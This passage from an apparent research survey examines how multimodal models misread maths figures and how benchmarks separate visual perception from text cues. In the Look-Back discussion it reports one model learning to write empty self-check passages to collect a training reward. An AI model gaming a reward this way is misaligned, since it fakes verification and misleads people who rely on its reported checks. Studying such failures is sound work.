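The arithmetic above gave special weight to a misread figure that the model never checks again. Several studies suggest that this is common. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that, in models' written reasoning, doubts about the argument peak midway through a solution, while doubts about the picture fade as it goes on. In the VisualSwap experiment, described in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026), researchers replaced the image after the model had reasoned about it, and the model rarely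 noticed.

Models that recover from a false start may not be using the picture to do so. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gives examples from a test that made models continue from wrong reasoning. One model began with the false statement that a boat was far from some potted plants, noticed an inconsistency and ended with the correct answer. Others relied on general knowledge, for instance that a kite is usually high in the sky and so unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. General knowledge is little help with a geometry figure, because a solver can't use it to work out whether a side is 13 or 18 long. To catch a misreading, the solver has to look at the figure again, unless the misreading leads to an impossible result such as a negative length.

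In *Look-Back*, Yang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to look back at the image as they reason. They first prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, to compare what it had written with the image in a marked passage of its reasoning. The model did so in 62% of its responses, and its average score over five maths benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 50.3%. It gained 3.3 points on the problems where it wrote such a passage.

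They then trained the model to write these passages, first on 10,000 example solutions and then by reinforcement learning with a small reward for including one. The average rose from 49.5% to 55.5% when the passage came during the reasoning, and to 56.4% when it came after a first complete solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone brought the same model to 53.9%, so looking back accounts for about 2 of the 6 or 7 points gained.

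Some evidence suggests that the model uses the picture in these passages. The share of its attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one) on the image rose from 2.96% to 4.23% inside them. Yang and colleagues also corrupted the visual analysis in the passages and found that many correct answers became wrong, though they give no number. They support the claim that attention moves to the right part of the figure only with example images, and they did not count how many misreadings the passages repaired.

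Rewarding a model for appearing to check its work is also risky. Under the same training, the older Qwen2-VL learned to write empty passages that earned the reward.

The gain of about 2 points is much smaller than the 24 points in the arithmetic, but the two numbers measure different things. The benchmarks in this experiment consist mostly of short problems, where even good correction would add little.

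### Ways of setting difficulty

If benchmarks need long problems, their makers need a way to identify hard ones. The simplest is to take the difficulty level from the source, such as the age group of a contest. The M3Kang results showed that these levels are a weak guide to how hard problems are for models. A benchmark that keeps only the highest levels may also test perception less, because the text of those problems supplies more of the information needed to solve them.

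Another way to measure difficulty is to count steps. For MAMath-Bench, annotators broke each reference solution into milestones, each with the conditions it needs, the rule it applies and the result it reaches. Easy problems have 1 to 3 milestones, medium ones 4 to 6, and hard ones 6 to 20. The count depends on the chosen solution, because a clever method may need fewer steps. The annotators accepted more than one sequence of milestones for 63 of the 800 problems.

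Most models did worse on text problems as the difficulty level rose, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on the hard problems than on the medium ones. The number of steps alone can't explain the decline, because the problems also range from primary school word problems to olympiad problems.

Wang and colleagues left pictures out of this analysis because the easy level contains only text. The same imbalance affects their comparison of formats, in which GPT-5.4, the best model, solved 79.65% of text problems and 35.7% of problems given as images. Half of the 400 or so text problems are easy. Even if GPT-5.4 solved all of these, it solved about 59% of the harder ones, so the difference in difficulty probably explains less than half of the 44-point gap.

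The third method sets the difficulty by how often a model solves each problem. For DeepVision-103K, a set of training problems, Sun and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem eight times. They dropped problems the model never solved as too hard or impossible to verify, and those it solved every time as too easy. Meng and colleagues filtered their training data the same way, which cut it from 75,514 problems to 54,931.

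The pass rate measures difficulty for a model directly, but it is noisy. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, it has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight attempts, so the filter would throw out most such problems even though they are solvable.

Benchmark makers who want hard items may remove every item that a strong model solves. This biases comparisons against that model. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a pool and their failures are unrelated. If the maker keeps only the items that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 80%, although they are equally good. In practice, models share many failures and their answers vary between attempts, so the bias is smaller, but it still works against the model used for filtering.

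Filtering also raises the share of items with wrong reference answers. If 20 of 1,000 items are faulty in this way and a model solves 90% of the others, removing the items it solves leaves 98 sound items and, very likely, all 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty items then rises from 2% to 17%.

A second model can check the answers, but this can bias the set against hard problems. Sun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to remove damaged questions and any problem where its answer disagreed with the reference, which discarded 22,000 of 99,000 problems. This check cannot distinguish a faulty reference answer from a hard problem that Gemini got wrong, so they acknowledge that it may have removed some valid hard problems. Many of the discarded problems must still have been bad, because a model trained on the checked set averaged 70.1% on four maths and logic benchmarks, compared with 67.9% for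 one trained without the check.

### Hard to see and short to solve

A problem can have a low pass rate because its solution is long or because its picture is difficult to read, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose a model reads a figure correctly half the time and then needs one reasoning step, which it gets right 97.5% of the time. It scores 49%. With the same accuracy per step, it would score 48% on a 20-step problem whose figure it misreads one time in five. The short problem leaves almost no reasoning errors to correct. This is the main objection to judging benchmarks by the number of steps, and Moonshot AI's PerceptionBench, where strong models fail on elementary visual questions, gives it some support.

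VisReason, the benchmark in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), contains 1,505 visual questions from everyday settings and puzzle collections, such as spotting differences between two pictures, counting patterns and solving sudokus. Ten graduate students, each working on the kinds of question they were good at, scored 71.4%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.5%. The testers ran it at a low reasoning effort to save money, so it would probably score higher at a higher setting.

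More reasoning helped only a little overall. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's average by 1.1 points, and GPT-5-mini gained 5.1 points between the lowest and highest effort settings. But the average hides large differences between tasks:

| GPT-5-mini's accuracy by reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 28.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| Spot the difference | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
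| 3D spatial reasoning | 30.8% | 28.5% | 26.9% |
| Pattern counting | 15.2% | 32.6% | 37.0% |
| Drawing conclusions from visual clues | 45.1% | 55.9% | 60.4% |

Extra reasoning did not improve scores for spotting differences, where people scored 77.4%. It seems to have helped a great deal with counting patterns, which also depends on careful looking. The counting category probably has only 46 questions, so the gain is about ten more correct answers, but that is too large to dismiss. A model can count in parts and write down its progress, but a comparison of two pictures is hard to put into words. Strict marking also lowers the scores for spotting differences, since the model has to draw a box that closely matches each one.

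Modern systems can write code to crop, enlarge and measure an image, as well as reason about it in words. *VIALS-AA*, published in November 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models independently, tests models with these abilities on 161 questions about scientific images, such as photographs of gels used to separate proteins. Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as correct only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 64%.

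Models that inspected the image more did not reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often. This compares different models, so it doesn't show that a given model would do equally well with fewer looks. A model that reads images less accurately may need the extra measurements to reach a similar score. In the cropping experiment by Ding and colleagues, cropping helped the model that chose the right region and hurt the one that did not.

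One question asked for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, which the solver had to read off a scale at the side of the gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right range, 40–50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same answer after measuring pixels and calculating the position on the scale. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, with grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70. It had apparently measured from the label printed beside the spot and slightly above it, and its later checks did not correct this. The calculation behind self-correction assumes that every error has a fixed chance of being repaired, but a model that keeps measuring from the wrong point has almost no chance of finding the mistake, however many times it looks.

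## Moving information out of the text, or taking the picture away

A correct final answer does not show whether the model read the figure or relied on the wording of the question. To find out, testers can change the model's input and see whether its score changes. They can move facts from the question into the figure, withhold the figure, or keep the question and alter the figure so that the right answer changes. These tests all give evidence about g, the probability in the first section's formula that a model answers correctly after misreading the figure, but none measures it exactly.

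### One problem in six versions

In *MATHVERSE*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first ran an experiment on 120 problems from three older collections. They deleted the phrases that repeated what the diagram showed. Most models scored lower with the diagram and the shortened text than with the full text and no diagram.

For a larger test they collected 2,612 high school problems, of which 1,746 are in plane geometry, 332 in solid geometry and 534 about functions. Annotators sorted the wording of each problem into three kinds of information:

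- Descriptive information is what anyone can see at a glance, for instance that the figure is a triangle with corners A, B and C.
- An implicit property takes a closer look but little mathematics. Examples are that two lines are perpendicular or that a function is periodic.
- An essential condition is a measurement or formula that the solver can't do without, such as the length of a side. The plain diagram does not show it.

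The annotators then wrote six versions of every problem, 15,672 in all. Applied to the triangle from the first section, their rules give the following:

| Version | Text the model receives | Picture the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | The figure shows a triangle with corners A, B and C. AB is perpendicular to BC. AB = 5 and AC = 13. What is the length of BC? | Triangle with a right-angle mark, no numbers |
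| Text-lite | AB is perpendicular to BC. AB = 5 and AC = 13. What is the length of BC? | Same |
| Text-only | Same text as text-dominant | None |
| Vision-intensive | AB = 5 and AC = 13. What is the length of BC? | Triangle with a right-angle mark, no numbers |
| Vision-dominant | AB is perpendicular to BC. What is the length of BC? | Same triangle, with 5 beside AB and 13 beside AC |
| Vision-only | An instruction to answer the question in the image | Triangle with both numbers, and the vision-dominant text printed beside it |

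Each comparison between two versions tests one kind of reading. Comparing text-dominant with text-lite results shows whether the model can get the basic layout from the drawing, and comparing text-dominant with text-only results shows what the drawing adds when the text already describes it.

The other comparisons start from text-lite. In the vision-intensive version, the model has to notice the right-angle mark at B. If it puts the right angle at A, it answers √194, or about 13.9. In the vision-dominant version, it has to read the numbers and match them to the correct sides. In the vision-only version, compared with vision-dominant, it also has to read the question from the image.

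None of the six versions matches the original triangle item, in which the right angle and the lengths both appear only in the drawing. Even in the vision-only version, words printed inside the image identify the perpendicular lines. MathVerse therefore tests relations and measurements separately, and generally does not require a model to get both from the drawing at once.

### MathVerse's results in 2024

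Zhang and colleagues tested models on a subset of 788 problems. They reported final-answer accuracy and a step score, for which GPT-4 models graded the written steps as well as the answer. The table gives both scores for two models of the time and final-answer accuracy for college students.

| Version | GPT-4V, steps | GPT-4V, answers | Qwen-VL-Max, steps | Qwen-VL-Max, answers | People, answers |
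|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 63.1 | 54.7 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | 56.6 | 41.4 | 37.7 | 26.1 | 70.9 |
| Text-only | 60.3 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| Vision-intensive | 51.4 | 34.9 | 33.6 | 24.1 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | 50.8 | 34.4 | 35.9 | 24.1 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | 50.3 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 21.4 | 66.7 |

GPT-4V's step score fell from 63.1 to 50.3 between the text-dominant and vision-only versions. Its final-answer accuracy fell more, by 23 points, compared with 4.5 points for people.

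More than half of that fall came from the first deletion. Removing the descriptive sentences lowered GPT-4V's score by 13.3 points but people's by only 0.3, because people could see the same facts in the figure. Removing the diagram and keeping the sentences lowered GPT-4V's score by only 6 points, so it evidently got more from the description of the figure than from the figure itself.

GPT-4V did use the diagram, though. It solved 41.4% of the text-lite problems, while plain GPT-4, given the same wording without the picture, solved 20.7%. The two models did about equally well on the text-only version (46.5% and 48.7%), so most of the difference on text-lite problems probably comes from the picture.

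GPT-4V's score fell 6.5 points when the implicit properties were removed from the text and 7.0 points when the measurements were moved into the diagram. These similar drops don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models see implicit properties fairly well and have more trouble reading measurements from a diagram. Weaker models did lose little when the implicit properties were removed, but their scores were lower to begin with.

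The paper's best-known finding is that some models did better without the diagram. Qwen-VL-Max gained 5.1 points on the step score and InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, gained 5.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models reading diagrams poorly and being distracted by them on problems they could otherwise solve. But without the diagram, the final-answer accuracy of the two models fell by 1.8 and 5.8 points respectively. The step scores may have risen because solutions written without a diagram contain fewer statements about the figure that a marker could reject. The evidence that diagrams did harm is therefore weak.

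### What else changes when the words go

The comparisons don't isolate perception, because the versions differ in more than where the model finds a fact. The sentence "AB is perpendicular to BC" states a fact and also suggests that the fact matters. Without the sentence, the solver has to see the right angle and realise that it is the key to the problem, which takes integration as well as perception.

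The new drawings also require a model to read text in the image. The annotators used PowerPoint to add the measurements to the diagrams and a plotting program to print the questions onto them. A model may fail the vision-only version because it misreads small print, which tells us little about its grasp of geometry. GPT-4V lost 2.8 points when the questions were moved into the image, so the added difficulty was small for that model, but it may be larger for one that shrinks its images heavily.

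Some of the gap between versions also comes from the editing. When a problem had little descriptive text, the annotators wrote more, and when a diagram already showed every measurement, they moved some measurements into the text. A few text-dominant problems are therefore wordier than the textbook originals, so a model's drop in accuracy from text-dominant to text-lite overstates how much it relies on the wording of ordinary problems.

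The text-only version has the opposite problem, because the text often leaves out part of what the figure shows. Students solved only 41.7% of the text-only problems, though they could have sketched the figures if the text had described them completely. With graphs of functions, for example, a sentence can name a curve without giving its shape.

The human scores are uncertain. Ten students took part, and each answered problems from only one version so that no one could carry information between versions. Each version had one or two students, so the 9.5-point drop in human scores from text-lite to vision-intensive may reflect differences between the students.

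Strong models still have trouble with problems presented entirely as images. GPT-5.4 solved only about a third of such problems in MAMath-Bench, the 2026 benchmark described in the previous section.

### Scores without the picture

A blind baseline is the score a model gets when the testers send the question and withhold the picture. It is cheap to run, needs no rewriting, and gives a first estimate of how far the text alone will take a model. In *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Du and colleagues ran it on five maths benchmarks. The results for GPT-4o are:

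| Benchmark | Without pictures | With pictures | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA (plane geometry) | 57.7% | 58.9% | 98% |
| MATH-Vision | 10.5% | 15.5% | 68% |
| MathVista | 30.7% | 53.1% | 58% |
| MathVerse | 25.4% | 46.8% | 54% |
| We-Math | 33.9% | 68.3% | 50% |

On GeoQA, including the pictures added only about nine correct answers out of 754 problems, so a score on that benchmark measures how well a model solves geometry problems stated in words. On We-Math and MathVerse, including the picture roughly doubled the score.

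The share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the picture, which Asadi and colleagues call the mirage score, can mislead when scores are low. Random guessing gets about 7% on MATH-Vision, and subtracting that from GPT-4o's scores with and without the picture lowers the share it keeps from 68% to about 40%.

Liu and colleagues also compared multimodal models with language models that accept only text. Qwen2.5-Math-72B averaged 36.1% over the five benchmarks, similar to four small multimodal models trained for maths, which averaged 35.2% to 40.1% with the pictures. The comparison favours the text-only model, which has ten times as many parameters. The four multimodal models scored 9 to 14 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter language model they are built on, which averaged 26.3% by itself. Some of that gain came from extra maths training, which improves reasoning with or without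 a picture.

### The prompt decides whether a model guesses

A blind baseline also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images. The model scored markedly lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Benchmark makers often ask a model to guess in order to find items that don't need their picture, and this result suggests that this method misses some.

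Many models describe a picture that isn't there when the prompt doesn't mention that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models with no image. On average, leading models of 2025 described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90–100% of the time.

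Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, found almost the opposite. They used problems for pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 from Illustrative Mathematics, a US school curriculum. Of 541 problems with one picture each, they judged that 376 needed the picture because the text alone did not determine a unique answer. A second rater checked a sample of 153 and agreed on whether the picture was needed for 88.2% of them.

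Six models from OpenAI and xAI, released in 2024 and 2025, attempted each of the 376 items three times with the figure and three times without it. With the figure, the best model, o4-mini, got 57.7% of the items right in at least two of three attempts, and the weakest, Grok 2, 34.0%. Without it, the models refused to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts.

The prompt explains much of the difference. Croteau and Heffernan asked for answers in a fixed format with a field for marking a problem as unsolvable and a list for the missing information, which made it easy for a model to decline. The high refusal rate shows that these models can recognise a missing figure when the prompt invites them to, but it is a poor guide to what they would do on an ordinary benchmark, where a refusal gets no credit.

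The option to declare a problem unsolvable can lower scores when the figure is present. Grok 4 labeled 31.7% of attempts unsolvable even with the picture, and the scoring counts these as wrong. Its 40.2% result therefore reflects both wrong solutions and excessive caution.

### Text, a guess or memory

A model can reach a right answer without the picture in at least three ways, and the score does not distinguish between them. Across the six models in Croteau and Heffernan's study, 198 of 6,768 attempts without the figure gave an answer, and 101 of those answers were right. Croteau and Heffernan call these right answers lucky, but luck probably played a small part, because most of the problems ask for a number or an expression and random guesses would almost never be right half the time.

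The models probably solved problems without the image when a natural assumption was correct. One item, for example, can be solved by assuming that a point lies midway along a number line from 0 to 6. Another requires the side lengths of a rectangle, 3 and 5, which the question does not state. A model that solved it without the image either guessed the right numbers or had been trained on the problem, which is possible because the curriculum is public.

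Liu and colleagues looked for signs that models were relying on the answer options. They shuffled the options and counted how often a model was right both before and after. MultiMath, one of the four small multimodal models, scored 74.4% on GeoQA with the original order. It was right in both orders only 7.1% of the time and chose the same answer only 8.6% of the time. On MathVerse and MathVista, it kept about four fifths of its correct answers after the shuffle.

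If GeoQA's items have four options, a model picking at random would choose the same answer twice about a quarter of the time. A rate of 8.6% is far lower, and would fit a model that kept choosing the same letter after the answers were reordered. Such a model could be right 74% of the time only if it had learned which letter goes with which problem. A fault in the items or in the test could also produce the pattern, and Liu and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset's quality.

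Even a good blind baseline gives only a rough estimate of g. A model that misreads a figure still has one that seems complete, so it does not refuse to answer, and it can use whatever it read correctly. Croteau and Heffernan compared three models that reason at length before answering with three that don't, and examined 83 items that one group solved and the other never did. In 15 of the reasoning models' 68 correct solutions, the model misread the figure at some step. Blind scores on the same kind of item were at most 2.7%.

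The audit included 68 items that only the reasoning models solved. On these items, the other models misread the figure in 58 of their failed solutions. These counts come only from items on which the two groups differed, so they are not error rates for the whole set. Reasoning models also misread figures. One item asks for the area of a parallelogram on a grid, with vertical sides 5 units long and 3 units apart. The model o4-mini counted the side length as 7 and answered 21 instead of 15.

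Researchers can also compare a model's answers to the same item with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label each answer given with the image as a mirage or not, then tests whether the model's internal activity predicts the label. The paper acknowledges that the label is only a proxy. A model may give the same answer both times because it ignored the picture, or because it read the picture but would also have guessed right without it.

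### Training without the pictures

Pictures can matter during training as well as in the test. Liu and colleagues built four multimodal models with the same design, each using visual maths training data published by other researchers. In the last of three training stages, the models learned from maths questions with pictures. The team repeated this stage twice, once with the pictures shuffled so that each question came with the wrong one, and once with no pictures.

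Shuffling the pictures lowered the average score over the five benchmarks by only 0.6 to 3.6 points, and removing them changed it by between +0.2 and −3.7 points. The same changes hurt a general image model far more. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, dropped from 79.2% to 60.8% without pictures and to 46.2% with the wrong ones.

This shows that the models learned little from the maths pictures in that stage. It does not show that a trained model ignores the picture in front of it, because all four had already learned from images in the two earlier stages. Results also varied around the averages. On MathVista, shuffling lowered two of the models' scores by 9.5 and 10.9 points, perhaps because many of its items are about charts and other pictures whose content the text does not repeat. On MATH-Vision, all the scores were near chance, so they could not have fallen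 much.

### One question, two pictures

Deleting words changes the problem, and deleting the picture often makes it unsolvable. A third approach keeps the question and edits the picture so that the correct answer changes. A model that relies only on the wording will give the same answer to both versions, so it can't get both right.

Liu and colleagues used this approach in HC-M3D, a set of 1,851 multiple-choice items, mainly plane geometry, from GeoQA, MathVista and a Chinese homework site. If annotators could draw the figure from the text, they removed some of the text's information. In one question, the bisectors of angles B and C of a triangle meet at O, and the solver must find angle BOC. The text originally gave angle A as 110°, so the solver could work out the answer, 90° + 110°/2 = 145°, without the figure. The annotators deleted the 110° from the text, so the solver has to read it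 from the drawing.

For 429 questions, there is also a second, similar picture with a different answer. In one item a point is moved along a circle, and in another the labels G and H are swapped. A model that doesn't detect the change gives the same answer to both pictures, so it gets at most one of them right and can score no more than 50% on these pairs.

| Model (2024) | Accuracy on the paired items | Both pictures right | Same answer to both |
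|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 19.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, largest version | 48.3% | 20.3% | 51.5% |
| MathLLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 37.2% | 8.4% | 75.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy of 45.8% is lower than a model could score without ever seeing the difference between the two pictures, though it looks respectable for hard geometry. When GPT-4o was right about one picture, it was right about the other only 42% of the time. Understanding the problem should have carried over to the other picture, but there is no sign that it did. Some repeated answers are due to chance, since random choices among four options would match a quarter of the time.

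The pairs give stronger evidence about how models read the picture than MathVerse's versions do, because the wording stays the same. They still don't show why a model failed. GPT-4o may have missed that G and H had changed places, or it may have detected the change but relied on the usual layout of such problems. For some pairs, the annotators also had to change the answer options, which weakens the control.

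Training with the wrong pictures lowered HC-M3D scores by 4 points for one model and 7 for another, a little more than it lowered the averages on the older benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suspected that the vision encoder was missing small differences and tried adding a second and third encoder. Scores on general image questions went up, but the HC-M3D score fell from 45.4% to about 40%.

### Ten variants of each question

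HC-M3D needed people to redraw each figure, but *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses programs. It has 501 short Python programs, one for each seed question, and each program picks random values, draws the figure and computes the answer. For the triangle, a program might choose AB = 6 and AC = 11, write these beside the sides, and return √(121 − 36) = √85, or about 9.2, so having memorised the 5-12-13 triangle would not help a model.

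Of the 501 programs, 470 draw a new picture each time and the other 31 change only the text. The variations include numbers, shapes, types of function, colours and the layout of networks. Zou and colleagues generated ten variants from each program, 5,010 questions in all, and computed two scores. Average-case accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and worst-case accuracy is the share of programs for which it gets all ten variants right.

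| Model (2024) | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an independent 64.8% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all ten variants right for 0.648¹⁰ of the seeds, or about 1%. If it always got either all or none of a seed's variants right, its worst-case score would equal its 64.8% average. Its actual worst-case score of 35.3% is about midway between these two figures, so it solved some seeds reliably and others only for certain values.

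One seed shows the graph of f(x) = |x − a|, which has a sharp corner at x = a, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. The answer is yes unless a is 0. GPT-4o was right when the corner was at the origin, but it got most of the shifted graphs wrong because it still placed the corner at 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to give 2π as the period of a wave whatever the graph showed. Such memorised answers occurred in only about 4% of the seeds it got wrong.

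Worst-case accuracy is a strict measure, since a model that gets each variant right 95% of the time, with errors at random, scores only 60%. Zou and colleagues argue that random slips are not the main cause of low scores, because models gave the same answer 92–99% of the time when asked the same question again. But they ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, so repeated answers were bound to agree. Better evidence is that for 21.8% of the seeds, GPT-4o solved some variants on every repetition and failed others on every repetition.

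Random values also change a problem's difficulty, because textbook authors choose numbers that work out neatly and a program usually doesn't. Zou and colleagues attribute 18.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors to calculation and suggest the awkward numbers as a cause. A model can therefore fail a variant that it read correctly. The human comparison is incomplete because the 20 students, who averaged 77.3%, saw only two variants of each seed and so have no ten-variant score.

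Generated questions protect against memorised answers, but the programs are public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of variants of the same 501 seeds. A high worst-case score would then show that the model had mastered those question types, but would be weak evidence that it could solve new ones. Average scores have risen since 2024, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 70.6%, given in the first section, is higher than any average in the table. However, that score doesn't show how many seeds the model can solve regardless of the values used.

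## How the kind of picture changes the result

Most of the items discussed so far use clean textbook figures, although MathVista also includes charts and photographs. Other benchmarks use snapshots of homework, sets of near-identical diagrams or stories told in pictures, and models score much lower on some of them. The maths usually changes too, so the picture is not always the cause of the lower scores. The most useful comparisons change only the picture.

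### Contest problems with and without figures

Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs*, compared items that have figures with items that don't. They collected papers from the Kangaroo school contest from 2014 to 2024 in English, French, Spanish and Catalan, and tested nine models. Six of the results are:

| Model | Items with figures | Items without figures |
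|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.4% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 15.0% | 16.5% |

The 30-point gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash does not measure perception, because the two columns contain different problems. Items with figures are more often about geometry or spatial puzzles, which may be harder for models even when someone describes the figure in words. Pupils in M3Kang scored better on figure items, but that doesn't show whether these items are harder for models, because pupils and models struggle with different problems.

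Igualde-Sáez and colleagues suggest that a model makes little use of diagrams if its score hardly changes between items with and without figures. The Llama result doesn't support this, because the model scored below random guessing on both and so could not solve either kind.

### Photographed homework

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MATHREAL*, tested models on photos taken by pupils. They started with 1.5 million photographed questions uploaded by users and used a classifier to pick out maths questions with figures. They kept only photos that three models all classified as showing one complete question with a figure that mattered. People then checked and transcribed the photos and labelled their faults, which left 2,000 questions from primary school to high school. Requiring all three models to agree probably removed the least legible photos.

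The model receives only a photo, which includes the question text. Feng and colleagues sorted the photos' faults into 14 kinds, including blur, glare, rotation and handwriting. They tested 40 multimodal models on a subset of 480 questions, many of which have several parts. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro did best, scoring 53.9% with credit for each correct part and 41.0% when every part had to be right. GPT-4o scored 23.0% and 13.5%.

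Of these questions, 175 also had a clean image. Llama 4 Maverick scored 12.0 points higher on the clean images, and Claude Sonnet 4, with its reasoning mode on, scored 11.8 points higher. The maths is identical in both versions, so most of the gap must come from perception. Rotation lowered some models' scores the most. It cut Claude Sonnet 4's strict score by about 25 points but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

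Some photos also show a pupil's marks on the figure or a handwritten answer that the clean image lacks, and these gave small gains to Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference in scores between clean and photographed versions can therefore understate the harm done by blur and tilt. The effects of single faults are uncertain because only 175 items are divided among 14 kinds of fault.

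Feng and colleagues also tested models with the content of the photos written out. Grok 4 scored 5.4% from the photo alone and 57.7% when it also had a human transcript of the question and a description of the figure. It could do much of the maths when given the content in words, but it could read almost nothing from the photos.

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 51.1% to 59.3% when it first transcribed the question, and to 61.9% when it also described the figure. All the added text came from the same photo, so the model could read more than it used when solving the problem in one pass. This suggests that it had trouble integrating what it read into its reasoning, though a second pass could help for other reasons too. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 16.5% to 13.5% under the same procedure, probably because its transcripts contained errors.

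Faulty reasoning also causes many of the failures on these photos. In samples of 100 failed answers from each of the two strongest models tested this way, one model had 41 failures from misread text or figures and 40 from faulty reasoning, and the other had 47 and 36.

### Geometry, function graphs and charts

The table shows average accuracy in the same experiment for different kinds of figure, with partial credit. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only language model, received the typed question and a written description of the figure, while the other two models received the photo.

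| Kind of question | Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane geometry | 56.2% | 51.3% | 56.3% |
| Solid geometry | 52.1% | 48.1% | 44.5% |
| Function graphs | 49.8% | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| Statistical charts | 66.7% | 62.6% | 77.0% |

Charts were the easiest kind for all three models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the regular layout of charts, which makes values easy to extract. But DeepSeek-R1 had the largest advantage on chart questions without being shown any charts, so the maths in these questions is probably easier. The strict scores are all consistent with only 33 chart questions and 43 function graphs in the subset, so each score for those kinds has a margin of error of about 15 points. The differences between geometry and function graphs are well within that margin.

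### The same university problem in three drawings

*MathSight* has 661 university-level items, each with three versions of its figure: the original, a photograph of a hand-drawn copy, and a photograph of a printed copy. Five graduate students made the hand-drawn copies. The typed question stays the same across all three versions.

| Model | Original | Hand-drawn | Photographed print |
|---|---|---|---|
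| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.9% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning mode | 35.6% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.7% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Twelve of the 14 models did better with the photographed print than with the original, the reverse of what happened with homework photos. The two tests differ in how much a model must read from the image. *MathSight* cropped each photo to the figure and supplied the question as typed text, so a model did not have to read a whole tilted page.

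On more than 80% of the items, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL each got the same result, right or wrong, on all three versions, which differed in drawing style. This consistency shows that the models tolerate changes in style, but not whether they used the figure. The researchers conclude that models "read" the picture without seeing it, but a model that read all three drawings perfectly would also get the same result each time.

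Some results suggest that the figure did matter. GPT-5 answered about 51 items correctly with the original figure but not with the photographed print, and about 27 correctly with the print but not with the original. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers also tested the redrawn and photographed figures at two sizes, and models did better with the larger size in 21 of 28 comparisons, by up to 4 points.

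The result that drew the most attention came from withholding the figures. Qwen3-VL scored 50.5% without them and 40.9% with them, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.7% without them and 33.7% with them. Taken at face value, Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved more university problems without figures than GPT-5 did with them. Text-only Qwen models of the same sizes scored about 24% on the same wording. The researchers think that multimodal training taught the models structure that helps even without a picture. A difference in prompts or marking between the runs seems a more likely cause of gaps this large than either that or pictures confusing the models. The researchers tested no other family of multimodal models without figures.

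### Does the figure matter less on harder problems?

The abstract of *MathSight* also states that visual information contributes less as problems get harder, a claim kept in the version published in July 2026. To support it, *MathSight* would need to compare scores with and without the figure at several levels of difficulty, but it reports only the overall gap. It also labels 603 of its 661 items as graduate level, and the remaining 58 are too few to measure a gap of ten points.

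The labels are also doubtful. At least 485 of the 543 calculus items are labeled graduate-level, although the researchers' own criteria list calculus among undergraduate courses. Models also did better on the graduate-level problems than on the undergraduate ones. The researchers attribute this to the small undergraduate set and its heavier arithmetic, but the result means the labels can't be used to measure difficulty.

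The claim may still be true of some collections, such as M3Kang, whose harder problems tend to give more of the information in words. This pattern comes from how people write the problems, and benchmark makers can avoid it.

Benchmark makers who want only hard problems can test strong models without the figures at each level of difficulty, to see whether the models can solve the problems from the text alone. They can also write problems that require a new fact from the figure at each step of the solution.

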